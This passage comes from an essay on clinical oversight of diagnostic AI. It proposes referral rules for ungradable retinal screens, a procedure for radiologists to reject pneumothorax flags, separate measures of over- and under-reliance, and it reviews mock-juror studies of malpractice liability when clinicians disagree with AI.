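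The specification should require a referral after a final refusal, and a manufacturer should report sensitivity with refused patients included. In the IDx-DR trial, the software refused 33 patients whose eyes the independent center had graded, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten, 208 patients had the disease, and the software detected 173 of them. If the clinic had sent the refused patients home, it would have found 83% of the cases. Referring all 33 would have raised the total to 183, or 88%, but 23 of those referrals would have been for people without the disease.

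An eye specialist examines patients who test positive and can correct false positives. This matters because only 60% of positive results in the first AEYE-DS study were right. No specialist checks a negative result, which IDx-DR words as "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months" (quoted in American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). A patient with a false negative may therefore wait a year to be screened again.

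About 1.1% of negative results in that AEYE-DS study were wrong. At that rate, a human reader who checks a random sample of 500 negatives each year, as one should, would find about five misses. If the error rate had not changed, more than ten would occur only about 2% of the time, so that is a sensible trigger for an investigation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking clinicians out of the process gives up their continual feedback, and the yearly sample replaces some of that information.

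The patient needs a written result that says software produced it, what the software looked for and how to ask for a human reading. In Europe, she may also have a right to human intervention under the GDPR if the result counts as a solely automated decision. Clinics should keep the photographs so that a specialist can review them.

The written result should also state the limits of the test. IDx-DR didn't flag six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it wasn't designed to detect that sign. The AEYE-DS studies excluded people with blurred vision or floaters, so anyone with those symptoms should see an eye specialist whatever the software reports.

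According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract instead of leaving it with clinicians, which the paper calls exceptional. A clinic buying a screener should ask for the same terms, since its staff can't detect a wrong result.

### A route for disagreement

A radiologist who reads the X-ray herself can disagree with the pneumothorax flag, and the hospital needs to decide what happens next. A workable procedure has five steps:

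1. Where practicable, she records her own reading before she sees the AI's finding.
2. If she disagrees, she rejects the flag in one step and picks a reason from a short list, such as "skin fold", "chest drain", "poor image" or "no finding visible".
3. If she is unsure, she orders another image or asks a second reader.
4. The hospital sends rejected flags, missed cases and final diagnoses to the manufacturer every month.
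5. If a wrong output harmed a patient or could have done so, the hospital also files an incident report.

Some products already require an independent first reading. The FDA cleared VisiRad XR, which marks possible lung nodules, as an aid "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation". It cleared Lung-CAD, which looks for overinflated lungs, for use during the reading.

Triage makes a fully independent reading difficult because the radiologist opens the X-ray early in response to the software's flag. CXRDetectAI makes a partly independent reading possible because it labels the X-ray "critical" in the worklist but stores the finding in a separate file. A hospital could ask the radiologist to read the image before opening that file. She would then know that the software had found something, but not whether it was a pneumothorax or fluid around the lung.

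The log needs to include true outcomes as well as the radiologist's reasons. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends designing systems to record inputs, predictions and true outcomes. Without the outcomes, a manufacturer that receives 50 rejected flags can't tell whether the software or the radiologists made the mistakes.

### Settling disagreements and counting overrides

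Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that letting the clinician's judgment always prevail, though simple, isn't enough. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which experienced endoscopists and software each judged whether polyps were a type that can become cancer. The endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time.

If the endoscopist and the AI each gave a yes-or-no answer for every polyp, exactly one was right whenever they disagreed. The three figures then imply that they disagreed about 17% of the polyps, and that the endoscopist was right in about 61% of those cases. Always siding with the clinician would give the wrong answer in about four in ten disagreements. This shows the need for a third opinion, but the study can't show how well one works because nobody arbitrated.

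A third opinion on the pneumothorax flag would add little work. At a hospital where 2% of X-rays show the condition, the software would flag about 546 of every 10,000 X-rays, based on Qure.ai's figures. Even if a second radiologist read every flagged X-ray, the number of readings would rise by only about 5%. She should see the first radiologist's opinion and the software's without knowing which is which.

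There is little public evidence on how often clinicians override diagnostic AI in routine use. The American rules for triage software don't require manufacturers to report override rates.

Even an accurate override rate says little about whether clinicians catch errors. Suppose two departments each receive 200 flags, of which 60 are wrong:

| | Department A | Department B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong flags rejected | 54 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
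| Right flags rejected | 6 of 140 | 36 of 140 |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 4% | 26% |

Both departments override 30% of flags, but department B accepts most of the wrong ones and rejects a quarter of the right ones. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the departments were performing equally well.

The right override rate also depends on the patients. A radiologist who never made a mistake would override 7% of the flags in Qure.ai's test and 65% at the hospital where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax. At that hospital, a target such as "overrides below 10%" would push her to accept false flags. The hospital should instead establish the true diagnosis for a random sample of accepted and rejected flags, and calculate over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

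### Time, hierarchy and liability

Clinicians are less likely to contest an output if doing so takes longer than accepting it. Accepting a flag and rejecting it should therefore take the same number of clicks, with free text optional. A trainee might also hesitate to reject a flag that a senior colleague has accepted, or to criticize software that the head of department chose. Sending disputes to a reader outside the trainee's line of management would help.

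The evidence for legal fears is stronger. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 1,334 people acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about the AI. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

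| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what she missed. Telling them how often the AI's positive results were wrong removed this effect in the brain bleed case but reduced it only slightly in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead author Michael Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right. A local error rate on the screen could therefore help the radiologist decide whether to reject a flag and later defend that decision.

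The radiologist was wrong in every version of the case. The experiment can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false flag and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment, so it measures only part of a radiologist's legal risk. Radiologists who worry mainly about that part will accept too many flags.

Recording a first reading may also offer some legal protection. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when she had read it both before and after seeing the result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.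 Reading twice may also take longer, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

The penalty for rejecting AI advice extends beyond missed findings and American jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. Among 1,202 Americans, a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when following the AI's advice and 4.74 when going against it. The dose was equally nonstandard in both cases, so the difference probably reflects attitudes to rejecting the AI.

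German physicians, whom courts there often appoint as experts, also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, neither group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting it.

These are individual judgments of short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. But a radiologist's behavior depends on what she expects a court to do, and reader studies don't capture her fear of legal consequences. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of lung cancer detection, acknowledges that its participants faced no such consequences. A hospital should tell its radiologists in writing that it will support a reasoned rejection of an AI output, and it should keep the recorded reason with the image.

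### How the requirement goes wrong

A hospital can meet every line of a specification on paper and still leave its clinicians unable to contest an output. These failures leave signs that a manager can look for:

| Failure | Sign | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor added a map only to satisfy an auditor | The vendor has no randomization test or reader study, and radiologists rarely open the map when it is optional | Remove the map, or require the missing tests |
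| Nobody has retuned the threshold | It is still the factory setting, and nobody knows what share of local flags are right | Repeat the 100-case test every year and after each update |
| Nobody reads the reasons for rejections | "Other" is the most common reason, and the same skin folds cause false flags month after month | Name a person who must review the reasons and reply |
| Refused photographs disappear from the screener's results | The number of patients screened exceeds the number with a result or a referral | Match every patient to one or the other each week |

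Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses and concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users gain experience. Radiologists may therefore stop opening a good map because they have learned when to trust the software. To tell whether this explains low use or the map was never useful, the hospital can compare how many false flags radiologists accept with and without the map.
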